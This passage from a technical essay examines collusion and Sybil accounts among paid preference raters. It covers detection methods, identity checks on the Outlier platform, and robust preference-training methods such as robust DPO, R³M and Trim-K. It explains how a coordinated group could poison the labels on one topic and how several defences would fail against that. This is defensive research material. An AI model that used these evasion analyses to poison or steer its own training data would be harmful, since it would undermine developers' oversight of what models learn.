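Paid raters usually have to take the items they are given. As the earlier arithmetic showed, random assignment removes much of a group's power to concentrate on a topic. It also removes the shared targets that these methods detect. With one label per comparison, each item is linked to only one rater, so the number of links in any set can't exceed the number of items. The simple FRAUDAR score is then below 1 for every possible set and can't distinguish colluders from other raters.

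Several labels per item don't help much. In a project the size of HelpSteer3, where 6,400 raters each supply about 25 labels across 40,000 comparisons, the whole dataset scores 3.4. If the platform assigned the work at random, a group of 40 accounts would supply 1,000 labels on about 990 different items and score slightly less than 1, so it would look less coordinated than the workforce as a whole.

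The platform still has other evidence about the accounts, though each kind has an innocent explanation or a way round it:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | A team that starts and stops together, or one person switching between accounts | Honest workers respond to the same new batch of tasks |
| Devices and internet addresses | Several accounts in one place | Families and housemates share them; fraudsters can hide them |
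| Payment details | Several accounts paying one person | The registered owner can collect the money and pass it on |
| Written explanations | Copied text | Strangers may use the same chatbot |

The search for synchronised behaviour would miss one person who works on two accounts in turn, because those accounts are never active together. Suppose two unrelated raters each have a 20% chance of working in any given hour, independently of each other. Over 100 hours, they would overlap in about four on average, and the chance that they never overlap is 1.7%. A lack of overlap could therefore support other evidence against a pair of accounts, but it would be useless for searching a large workforce, because about 850,000 of every 50 million unrelated pairs would show no overlap by chance. Raters with different schedules, such as a student who works in the evenings and a parent who works in the mornings,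 may also never overlap.

Checking internet addresses works poorly against people who expect it. *HoloScope* (2017) notes that fraudsters can use large pools of addresses to change their apparent location and provider. One advert that AlgorithmWatch found in the market for Outlier accounts offered free training and "proxies", which hide a user's real address. Payment details are probably better evidence, since someone has to receive the money. But when an account's owner splits the pay with the person who does the work, the payment details identify only the owner.

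### One person behind many accounts

The name "Sybil" comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. Douceur showed that, except under unrealistic conditions, a system can't tell that two accounts belong to different people without a central authority to vouch for them.

The system could require each account to complete a task that takes resources, such as solving a puzzle. Someone with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant could still support ten accounts. That limit holds only if the system tests every account at once, because someone tested on one account after another can reuse the same resources and create any number of accounts.

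A platform could limit Sybil accounts by making all raters take a test in the same ten minutes, because one person's attention would stretch to only one account. This would be hard on workers in distant time zones, and a team of ten could still take the test on ten accounts. AI agents weaken the defense further, because one person could use forty agents to take the test on forty accounts.

Some social networks try to use friendships to detect Sybil accounts without relying on an authority. Gong, Frank and Mittal (2013) base *SybilBelief* on the observation that an attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but can persuade only a limited number of honest users to link to them. Sybil accounts therefore tend to form a cluster with few links to honest users.

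SybilBelief starts with a few accounts that the operator already knows to be honest or false, and spreads this information along the links. If an account's neighbours are known, the probability that it is honest is

P(honest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h − Σ J_u x_u))

Here x_u is +1 for an honest neighbour and −1 for a Sybil, J_u is the strength of the link, and h is any other evidence about the account. If there is no other evidence and every link has strength 1, an account connected to one honest user and three Sybils has a 12% chance of being honest. The method can tolerate mistakes in the starting information, in some cases when 49% of it is wrong.

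The method works only on networks whose links separate Sybils from honest users. Gong and colleagues report that friendships on RenRen, a large Chinese social network, didn't do this, so methods of this type shouldn't be used there. They worked reasonably well on Tuenti, a Spanish network that people joined by invitation. Rating platforms don't usually have friendship links. The nearest equivalent might be a record of who recruited whom, or of which accounts have shared a device or a bank account. Most honest raters would have no such links, so the method couldn't assess them.

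*Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that groups workers who answer alike and then uses known-answer questions to decide which groups are bad. Grouping lets the platform combine results across accounts. Five questions are a poor test of one account, because a random clicker has a 19% chance of getting at least four of five two-way questions right. But if 40 linked accounts each answer a different set of five questions, the platform has 200 answers. Random clicking would score about 50% on these, with a standard error of 3.5 points, far below the 90% or more expected of careful raters.

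The questions need to be different, because forty accounts that copy the same five answers provide no more information than one. Grouping accounts by their answers requires overlap that most preference datasets lack, so a platform would often do better to group them by evidence of ownership and use the answers only to judge the groups.

Combining the records of accounts with the same owner could also help expose a steering group that lies on one topic. In the earlier example, one account had too few labels on that topic for an expert audit to catch it, but two accounts together would have enough.

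### Influence that accounts have to earn

A platform could give new accounts so little influence that having many of them isn't worthwhile, rather than trying to identify every Sybil. *The Influence Limiter* (2007), by Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami, proposes such a rule for recommendation sites, where raters help predict whether a particular user will like something and the user's own verdict arrives later.

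Each rater has a reputation R, which starts close to zero. Raters give their predictions in turn, and each one moves the site's current prediction part of the way towards their own:

new prediction = (1 − β) × old prediction + β × rater's prediction, where β = min(1, R)

When the true answer arrives, the rater's reputation changes by

β × (error of the old prediction − error of the rater's prediction)

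The error is the squared difference between a prediction and the truth, which is 1 for a good item and 0 for a bad one. Suppose the current prediction is 0.5, and a new rater with a reputation of 0.01 predicts 1. If the item turns out to be good, the current prediction's error is 0.25 and the rater's is 0, so the rater's reputation grows by 25%, to 0.0125. After 21 successes like this, it would exceed 1, and the rater would have full influence.

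Raters therefore earn influence by rating an item correctly before the site's prediction is correct. If a trusted rater has already moved the prediction to 1, an account that copies that rater gains no influence.

The rule also limits the damage from Sybils. Squared error is convex, so moving the prediction a fraction β of the way towards the rater's improves it by at least β times the improvement from moving all the way. The site therefore gains at least as much accuracy as the rater gains in reputation, and never loses more than the rater loses. Since β is never larger than R and the two errors differ by at most 1, a reputation can't fall below zero, so an account's total net harm can't exceed its starting reputation.

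Forty accounts that start at 0.01 can together do at most 0.4 units of net harm, less than the error from getting one item completely wrong. If the owner opens more accounts, the platform can compensate by lowering the starting value, but honest newcomers then have to wait longer before their ratings count.

Because the limit is on net damage, a steering group could earn influence on ordinary topics and then use it on the topic it wants to steer. An account that had honestly earned a reputation of 5 could turn five correct predictions completely wrong before its influence ran out. The site would still have gained overall, but all the damage could fall on that one topic.

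The rule also depends on the correct answer eventually becoming known. If nobody ever checks a topic, an account can use its influence there without losing any reputation. On a recommendation site, the user's own verdict eventually settles most questions. A developer who collects preference labels would have to supply trusted labels, including on the topics that someone might want to influence.

### Agreement across a divide

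Community Notes, the system that adds readers' corrections to posts on X, avoids the need for known answers. Contributors write notes and rate each other's, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In the published core model, the predicted rating by user u of note n is

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u allows for how generous the user is, and f_u and f_n are the user's and the note's viewpoints, which the model learns from past ratings. If the two viewpoints are similar, f_u × f_n is positive and explains part of the user's approval. The rest goes into i_n, the note's own score, which has to pass a threshold.

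Suppose raters fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and ignore the differences in generosity and the penalties that keep the estimates small. Eighty raters from one camp all approve of note A, and 20 from the other all reject it. The model fits these ratings with a baseline of 0.5 and a viewpoint effect of 0.5. If 70% of each camp approve of note B, its baseline is 0.7. Note B therefore ranks higher, although 80% of raters approve of note A.

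Averaging the approval of two camps to get the baseline is an obstacle for a steering group that resembles one camp. Suppose 30% of each camp approve of a note that the group wants to promote. If the group's past ratings place all its accounts in one camp, it can raise that camp's approval to nearly 100%, but the baseline can't rise above 65%, however many accounts the group has. To go further, the group would have to give some of its accounts a history in the other camp. That takes patience, but a group that can behave honestly on ordinary topics can presumably also imitate two points of view.

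Blocking a note is easier, because only one camp has to withhold its approval. If 70% of each camp likes a note, the same one-sided group could pull its baseline down to 35%. Truong, Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). They found that bad raters making up only 5–20% of the total could suppress helpful notes of their choice. The algorithm also withheld many helpful notes when nobody was manipulating it.

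A developer could similarly train a reward model to favour responses that people with different viewpoints both prefer. This method would need enough ratings from each person to estimate their viewpoint, and 25 labels on items that few others have seen may not be enough. It would also treat a sincere minority much like a group trying to steer the model. That may be acceptable for a correction that everyone will read, but it is harder to defend when the question mainly concerns the minority, because the majority could veto the answer that the people affected prefer.

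### What identity checks cost workers

Given Douceur's result, platforms can still rely on an authority that checks who people are. Outlier, for example, requires its workers to prove their identity through Persona, a verification company. These checks are now part of a legal dispute.

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, which runs Outlier, with two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the company collects huge amounts of personal data and forces people through invasive biometric checks before they can earn money. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) groups the allegations into advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, repeated checks by Persona,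 and unanswered requests from workers for their own data.

According to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), workers had to submit identity documents and videos of their faces, and the complaints allege that Outlier repeated these checks without explanation. The complaints also describe up to 19 trackers, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds.

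Scale rejected the allegations the next day, calling them "unfounded and inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters quoted in EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

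*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under Scale's own policies, Outlier may collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and may keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. The policies also describe a separate tool that, on some projects, captures the worker's screen about once a minute. These images can include private messages or other people's information. Workers can refuse, but then can't do paid work on those projects. Scale's notice about the tool gives the company's "legitimate interests", not consent, as the legal basis under European data protection law.

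These measures differ in how much they help against bad raters. An identity check makes Sybil accounts harder to create, because each one needs a document and a face. A check at sign-up does little against a rented account, since the real owner can pass it and then hand over the password. Repeating the check at unpredictable times is more effective. That is a reasonable argument for doing it, but it doesn't justify leaving workers without an explanation. Screen images could reveal someone copying from a chatbot, but advertising trackers have no obvious use against bad raters.

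Monitoring can also get honest people punished. According to Popular AI, workers can have their accounts suspended or pay withheld after an automated detection, in severe cases over a single image. Suppose the software checks one image a minute and wrongly flags one in 100,000. Someone who works 20 hours a week for 50 weeks would produce 60,000 images and have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Scale hasn't published an error rate, so the real chance could be much lower or higher, but a check that runs this often needs to be extremely accurate before anyone loses pay over one result.

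The platform's incentives may add to the problem it is policing. Bot Mutiny recounts that Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for two years, told Reuters that it had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A worker would have to finish a task about every seven minutes without sleeping, which creates an obvious temptation to share the account with a friend or give some of the work to a chatbot.

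Even a perfect identity check would only ensure that each account belongs to a different person. It wouldn't stop 40 real people from agreeing on their answers or consulting the same chatbot. Identity checks are therefore most justified where one person could profit from many accounts, and not everyone needs the same checks. A platform could start with the records it already keeps to pay people, and ask for a new face check only when several accounts appear to have the same owner. Honest housemates who share a computer would still have to prove they are different people, but most workers wouldn't have to keep scanning their faces.

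## Robust preference training and the assumptions that fail

Some coordinated labels will pass every check on raters and accounts, so developers also look for training methods that tolerate bad labels. These methods mostly rely on assumptions about the errors, such as that errors are random or rare, rather than trying to identify who is colluding. Raters working together can often make those assumptions false.

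### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each label with the same probability ε, which is below one half and which the developer knows. Their method, robust DPO, replaces the ordinary loss on each label with

robust loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL_flipped] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the DPO loss on the label as reported and L_flipped is the loss on the opposite label.

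On average, this cancels the effect of random flips. Let T be the ordinary loss on the true label and F the loss on its opposite. The developer sees the true label with probability 1 − ε and the opposite one with probability ε, so the expected robust loss is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)T − εF] + ε[(1 − ε)F − εT]} / (1 − 2ε)

The two terms in F cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]T / (1 − 2ε) = T. In the rice example, the loss was 0.31 for one label and 1.31 for the other. Suppose the first label is the true one and ε is 0.2. The robust loss is then −0.02 when the developer sees the true label and 1.65 when they see the flipped one. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.31, the same as the original loss for the true label.

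The correction needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained model's shortfall is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. With ε = 0.3, a developer would need about six times as many labels to get the same bound as with clean data.

Robust DPO also helps with real language models, though it doesn't undo all the damage. Luo and colleagues gave it the true flip rate in the experiment described earlier, where 50% means matching DPO trained on the original labels. With 30% random flips, robust DPO reached 40.0%, ordinary DPO 34.5%, and conservative DPO, an older variant, 29.9%. Conservative DPO adds the εL_flipped term instead of subtracting it, which makes the model less confident without removing the bias.

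### When 4% of the labels are 80% of a topic

Suppose a steering group flips 4% of all labels, and all the flips fall within a topic that holds 5% of the data. The contamination fraction is 4%, but the local share is 80%. If 90% of honest raters prefer the better response, its observed rate on that topic is

q = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

A model that fits the robust loss exactly would then learn the rate

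(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.26 − 0.04) / 0.92 = 0.24

After the correction, the preference is still reversed, slightly more strongly than before. If the same number of flips had been spread evenly across the whole dataset, the observed rate would have been 0.868 and the correction would have returned exactly 0.90.

The reason is clearer if we look at how far each rate is from one half:

corrected rate − ½ = (q − ½) / (1 − 2ε)

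Random flips shrink the better response's lead, and robust DPO restores it. It also enlarges a false lead, so it can never change which response is ahead. Setting ε to the topic's true flip rate of 0.8 would give the right answer, 0.9, but the method requires ε to be below one half, and the developer would have to know which topic the group had chosen.

The usual way of choosing ε wouldn't reveal the problem either. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-back labels, but those labels would also contain the group's flips.

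*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tests robust DPO against random label flips and against flips chosen to push the model towards a target the researchers had picked. The experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, and a simple model that scores responses from fixed text features. With 30% of the labels flipped, the researchers measured how far each trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels, with 0 meaning no difference. Robust DPO was closer to the clean model than ordinary DPO when the flips were random (0.010 versus 0.041), but farther from it when the flips were chosen (1.079 versus 0.289).

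The method was by far the best of those tested against the random flips it assumes, but the worst against targeted flips. Correcting for 30% random flips multiplies every lead by 2.5, which probably explains much of this result.

### When the honest labels look like the mistakes

Other methods try to identify individual bad labels. R³M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adds an adjustment δ to each comparison in the Bradley–Terry model:

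P(reported preference) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + δ)

A large positive δ lets the model explain a strange label without changing its scores. Training adds a penalty of λ|δ| for each label, known as an l1 penalty, which keeps most adjustments at zero if λ is large enough. For given scores, the best adjustment is

δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − (r_chosen − r_rejected))

This limits how much any one label can affect training. In ordinary training, a label changes the scores with a strength of one minus the probability that the model gives that label. If a rater chooses a response that the model scores 2 points below the other, the strength is 0.88. R³M caps the strength at λ. If λ is 0.3, the adjustment for this label is 2.85, which reduces its strength to 0.3.

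That is helpful when the surprising labels are the wrong ones. In the 4% example, though, the group supplies most of the labels on its topic, so the model learns the group's preference and the honest labels become the surprising ones. Training settles where the pulls balance. If P is the rate at which the model expects the better response to win, this happens when

0.26 × 0.3 = 0.74 × P

so P is about 0.11. Ordinary training would have given 0.26. R³M has made the reversal much stronger by treating honest votes as mistakes.

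Bukharin and colleagues allow for deliberate corruption in their theory. They prove that the average squared error in the learned scores is at most a constant times

(s + number of scores to learn) / n

where s is the number of corrupted labels and n the total number. For the error to vanish, s has to grow more slowly than n. A hundred bad labels in 10,000 and a thousand in a million would fit that pattern. A group that always does 4% of the work would not, because s/n would stay at 0.04 however many labels the developer bought. The error is also an average over the comparisons in the data, so a topic with 5% of them contributes only a twentieth of its error.

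R³M beat standard training on three simulated robot tasks with three kinds of faulty rater. Raters of one kind all gave too much weight to the most recent moments of each robot's movement. Because they shared this bias, the result is some evidence that R³M can help with correlated errors. For language models, the added noise was random label flips. These tests didn't include a group trying to reverse one kind of preference.

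Reliability-weighted DPO (Luo et al., October 2026) uses the same mixture as Crowd-BT but estimates a weight for each label instead of each rater, so it works without rater identities. Training uses a label as given when its weight is 1, ignores it at ½ and reverses it at 0. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label.

Luo and colleagues show that there is a limit to how reliably anyone can tell from a single label whether it was flipped. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, even someone who knows the true scores will be wrong at least 1/(1 + e^d) of the time, where d is the score gap. That is 27% for a gap of 1 and about 5% for a gap of 3. Flips on close comparisons are therefore hard to detect even when the errors are independent.

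The method starts from an ordinary DPO model, and its guarantee holds only if this first model favours roughly the right features. Luo and colleagues point out that flipping a minority of the preference labels can prevent this if the flips depend on the content of the responses. The first model then learns the wrong preference, and the reweighting stays close to it.

In the paper's simulations, when label flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle between the learned and true directions of preference was 0.591 for ordinary DPO and 0.566 for the new reweighting method. With all the flips corrected, it was 0.153, so reweighting removed only about 6% of the angular error caused by the flips. It reduced the overall error more, from 0.666 to 0.526, mainly by improving the size of the learned scores.

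Luo and colleagues tested the method on a language model after flipping 30% of its training labels at random. It still won 55.1% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels. It won 52.8% when no labels had been flipped, which means much of its advantage can't come from repairing those flips. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others. They didn't test the language model with flips that depended on content.

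In the label-flip experiments, Dr. DPO provides a more direct test of discounting surprising labels, because it gives less weight to labels that the model fits badly. Under the targeted flips, its distance from the clean model was 1.066, almost as far as robust DPO's. Labels that the model fits badly may be honest, especially after an attack has moved the model.

### Noise that depends on the item

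Flips can be common on one topic and rare on another, so an obvious improvement is to let the error rate vary. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates the chance of a flip from features of each comparison. According to Luo and colleagues, the method's estimates converge on the right answer only if its model of that chance is correct.

The labels may not be enough to check this. If 26% of the labels favor a response, that is equally consistent with honest raters of whom 26% prefer it and with a 90% preference where 80% of the labels were flipped.

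Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, uses similar items to identify suspect labels in ratings of single responses. It compares each labelled response with other responses and the model's predicted ratings for them, and calculates a mismatch score that is high when the texts differ in meaning or the ratings disagree. It then pairs labels with predictions to minimise the total mismatch. The method only has to match a fraction κ of the data, so it can leave out labels that contradict the ratings of similar responses. In a small artificial example, setting κ to 0.6 removed all the bad labels.

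A steering group with a local majority would probably cause this method to remove honest raters' labels, although that is an inference from how the method works. Suppose a similar rule could drop up to 4% of all labels in our example. The labels favouring the better response make up 26% of the topic's labels, or 1.3% of the dataset, and the rule could drop them all because they contradict most labels on similar items. The flipped share of the topic's remaining labels would then be 0.72/0.74, or 97%, up from 80%.

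SelectiveRM should do better when honest raters are the majority on every topic. Unlike robust DPO, it doesn't require the same error rate everywhere, but it does require good labels to outnumber bad ones among the items it treats as similar.

### Guarantees against any pattern of errors

Some theorems cover collusion because they make no assumption about how the bad labels arose. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an attacker inspect the whole dataset and change up to a fraction ε of it in any way, including both responses and labels. Colluding raters have less power than this attacker, so the guarantee covers them too.

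Their method first learns a reward model by trimming:

1. Start with equal scores and keep the 1 − ε share of labels that the current model explains best.
2. Fit the model to those labels.
3. Repeat until the fit stops improving by more than a small amount.

Extra steps deal with edited responses. In its general form, the method then finds a set of reward models that are plausible given the data and trains a policy to do well even under the least favourable one.

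The guarantee limits how much worse the final policy can be than the best one, and that limit depends on how well the data cover the possible responses. Under uniform coverage, the comparisons have to vary enough in every feature that affects the score. The weaker conditions mainly require the data to cover what the best policy would do.

| Condition on the data | How the limit depends on ε | Value at ε = 4% | Value at ε = 1% |
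|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | ε × exp(√ln(1/ε)) | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Low relative condition number, when ε is small | ε^¼ | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Each value multiplies other quantities that differ from row to row, so the rows don't show which condition gives the smallest error. They do show that cutting ε helps less under the weakest dependence. None of the limits contains the number of labels, so collecting more data can't bring them to zero.

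No method could remove this error completely. Suppose a group flips a random half of the labels on a topic that makes up 8% of the data. This changes 4% of all labels, and every comparison on the topic now splits evenly, whatever the honest raters preferred. Collecting more labels with the same pattern would not reveal their preferences.

The guarantee also permits the reversal in the 4% example, where 3.7% of all labels are on the topic and go against the better response, while 1.3% are on the topic and favour it. A trimming method with a 4% allowance could discard either set. It would tend to discard the 1.3%, because that gives a better fit by leaving more of the allowance for labels elsewhere that fit poorly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits only the average loss, like the guarantee from Steinhardt and colleagues.

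The coverage condition has the same weakness. Under uniform coverage, the limit is divided by ξ, which measures how much the comparisons vary in the least-covered direction. If only 5% of the comparisons involve a topic's main feature, ξ is roughly 0.05 at most. At ξ = 0.05, ε/ξ is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, the same as the local share.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which extends this approach to several interacting agents, explains that learning from preferences requires data that covers the differences between the two options being compared. A dataset might contain thousands of answers about medicines, but if both answers in every pair were equally cautious, the labels would show nothing about how much caution people want.

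The limits are also too loose for a developer to predict how much damage to expect. With 384 features, the number in the label-flip experiments, the second row's formula for a single response includes 384^1.5 × 0.2, or about 1,500, but in the same theory no two policies can differ by more than about 40 points. The formula is still useful for showing how the error grows with ε.

### A budget of label flips

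The defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* deals with a weaker attacker, who can reverse up to K labels but can't change the text. It removes the comparisons where a flip would do the most damage, without trying to find the flipped labels.

A label pulls the model towards the chosen response with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that label. The opposite label would pull in the other direction with strength p. A flip therefore changes the total pull by 1 whatever the model currently believes, multiplied by how much the two responses differ. In the simple model that the researchers study, this difference stays fixed during training, so they can calculate the effect of every possible flip beforehand:

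impact = β × size of the difference between the responses' features

Here β is the DPO setting that controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting version. The impact is the same whichever response the rater chose, so an attacker can't disguise it by flipping the label.

The basic defence, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the highest impact and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. The researchers prove a limit on how much any set of up to K flips can change the trained model, even if the attacker knows the defence.

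This guarantee doesn't show that Trim-K is safer than undefended DPO, so the case for using Trim-K rests on the experiments. If S is the sum of the K highest impacts and N is the number of comparisons, K flips can change the average training step of undefended DPO by at most S/N. The limit a developer can calculate for Trim-K is S/N plus further terms, because removing good labels also changes the training. A tighter limit exists, but it depends on the clean labels, which the developer doesn't have.

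Those experiments gave mixed results. The table shows the distance from the clean model after 30% of the labels were flipped. In some versions, the researchers added a penalty that kept the model closer to its starting point.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with the penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
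| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted flips, it removed only 42% of the bad labels, along with many good ones, and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Most of the improvement in that column came from the penalty. But the penalty also moved the model 0.069 away from the clean one when there were no flips.

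Against a smaller attack, the defence could do more harm than the attacker. In a separate test on three datasets with 5% of the labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty left the model at least twice as far from the clean one as ordinary DPO did. It did clearly better than ordinary DPO when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped. The smaller attacks fell further short of their intended target, so a more effective 5% attack might give a different result.

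The developer also has to choose K. If it is too small, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too large, training loses good data. The researchers tried choosing K by comparing the results with a model trained on clean labels, which a real developer wouldn't have. The attacker flipped 20% of the labels in these tests, but the chosen K was at least that high in only 15 of 36 cases.

Limits on accounts could provide a more useful estimate of K. In a project the size of HelpSteer3, a developer who thought a group could control at most 40 accounts might set K at 1,000, the number of labels those accounts would supply. That estimate would be much less reliable if people could open new accounts freely or label as much as they liked.

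Trim-K might not help on a small topic either. If the comparisons in our 4% example had typical impacts, it would remove about 4% of them, flipped and honest alike, so the local share would stay at 80%. The experiments measured average distance over many prompts, so a failure like this could easily go unnoticed.

### Protecting groups with different preferences

Discounting unusual labels can mean ignoring people who sincerely disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' combined feedback would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though some students depend on that information.

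Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model can't properly represent such different preferences. They use an EM algorithm to sort the data into groups and learn a reward model for each. The language model then learns to maximise the lowest of the groups' expected scores:

maximise over policies: min(score for group 1, score for group 2, …)

In experiments with GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B, this method improved results when people had different preferences, but it takes a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025) points out that it needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing aims can make training unstable.

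Suppose the chatbot mentions the grant in a share x of its answers. Low-income students get a score of x, everyone else gets 1 − x, and we ignore the penalty for changing the model. Maximising the average score gives x = 0 if low-income students are 20% of users, whereas maximising the lower of the two scores gives x = ½.

The size of the minority doesn't affect the second answer, so even a 1% minority would get x = ½ if it had its own reward model. The method is meant to do this, but it could also give forty colluding accounts as much influence on a disputed question as thousands of honest raters, if the algorithm recognised those accounts as a group. They might also be easier to recognise than a real minority, because they can agree on every answer. This is an inference from the objective, not an experimental result.

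A very small group might not get its own reward model, since the developer limits the number of models. The result also depends on how the developer puts the groups' scores on a common scale. Preference labels give only the differences between scores, so the developer can't tell from them which group is worse off overall.

Group-robust optimisation applies the same principle to the training loss by giving more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst. If the groups come from the raters' stated backgrounds, colluders could claim to belong to a small group and supply most of its labels. Their labels would then get extra weight whenever the model fit that group worst. This too is an inference.

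Giving extra weight to badly fitted labels can help the attacker, but it could help honest raters once colluders have a majority on a topic, because the honest labels are then the ones the model fits badly. The label-flip experiments tested KLDPO, which gives more weight to individual labels with a high loss. Its distance was 0.107 under the targeted flips, compared with 0.289 for ordinary DPO. But its distance was already 0.089 with no flips, so this stability has a drawback even when nobody is cheating.

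Mixtures of reward models can also separate preferences by content. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four "experts", each of which scores a robot's movements in its own way. A router weights the experts differently for each movement, and an extra term in the training loss encourages it to use all four equally on average. PrefMoE had the highest average score in each of three sets of robot tasks, although other methods scored higher on some individual tasks. The tests used crowdworkers' labels, and some of the tests also flipped labels at random.

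For a chatbot, such a router might send most questions about one topic to the same expert. If a steering group controlled the labels on that topic, this routing could keep the group's preference out of the other experts, but the expert for that topic would still learn it. The term that pushes the router to use experts equally might also give that expert more work than its share of the data justified. The effect could be small, because Yuan and colleagues give this term a weight of only 0.01. Their experiments don't test either possibility.

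Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that preserves disagreement in the labels by learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. When they trained it on labels from two sets of instructions, one asking for helpful answers and the other for harmless ones, it detected where the two aims conflicted. Marking down responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safety training.

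This could help a developer find a topic that needs an expert audit. But if the system automatically marks down disputed responses, a small group might be able to suppress an answer just by creating a dispute. If the group supplied nearly all the labels on a topic, there would be little disagreement to detect. Both points are inferences from the design.

### Assumptions and tests

| Method | Main assumption | Does coordination break it? | What the researchers tested |
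|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Random flips at one known rate below one half | Yes, because it strengthens a false majority | Random flips; in later work, highest-impact and targeted flips |
| R³M | Bad labels become a smaller share as the dataset grows | Yes, if a group does a steady share of the work | Three kinds of faulty rater on robot tasks; random flips on text |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | The first model favours roughly the right features | Yes, if the group's flips mislead that model | Random and feature-based flips in simulations; random flips with a language model |
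| SelectiveRM | Good labels outnumber bad ones among similar items | Probably, where the group has a local majority (inference) | Reward-model benchmarks with noisy labels |
| Trimming by Mandal and colleagues | Known ε and good coverage | The guarantee holds, but a small topic can still be reversed | Mathematical proofs for linear models |
| Trim-K | Known maximum number of flips and a log-linear model | The guarantee holds, but a small topic can still be reversed | Random, highest-impact and targeted flips, mostly with simple models of text |
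| MaxMin-RLHF | The groups found in the labels deserve protection | Probably, if colluders get their own reward model (inference) | Differing preferences with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B |
| PrefMoE | Conflicting labels reflect different ways of judging | Possibly, on a topic the group controls (inference) | Robot tasks with crowdworkers' labels and added random flips |
| Distributional preference learning | Disagreement reveals differences that the data don't record | Possibly, if a group creates or hides disagreement (inference) | A small simulation; mixed labels for helpfulness and harmlessness |

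## Payment rules and raters who misreport on purpose

Every method so far takes raters' behaviour as given, but a platform can also try to change it by making careful, honest answers the most profitable ones. If the platform has no trusted answers to check against, it has to base pay on how each rater's answers compare with other people's, which economists call peer prediction.

### Paying raters to match

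The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two raters whenever they give the same answer to the same item. Suppose that a match pays each rater a dollar, that either response in a pair is equally likely to be better, and that honest raters are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest raters match on 58% of items, so each earns an average of 58 cents per item. But if everyone always picks the response on the left, they earn the full dollar every time without reading anything.

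Changing the payments doesn't solve this if the raters share only one item. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 result by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings about two raters and a question with two possible answers. If a payment rule uses only the raters' two answers and makes honesty stable, meaning that neither rater can gain by lying alone, there is always another stable outcome that pays them more than honesty and in which their answers reveal nothing about the item.

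Output agreement can also discourage honesty when nobody colludes. Suppose raters are 70% accurate and the longer response is better in 90% of comparisons, but a rater thinks the shorter one is better in a particular comparison. The shorter response then has only a 21% chance of being better, and another honest rater would pick it 38% of the time. Picking the longer one therefore pays more, and the data would lose the comparisons in which length is misleading. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes a generalisation of output agreement, the peer truth serum, that works under a weaker condition.

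### Subtracting blind agreement

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed comparing raters on several items. For each shared item,

pay = match on that item − match between answers to two different items

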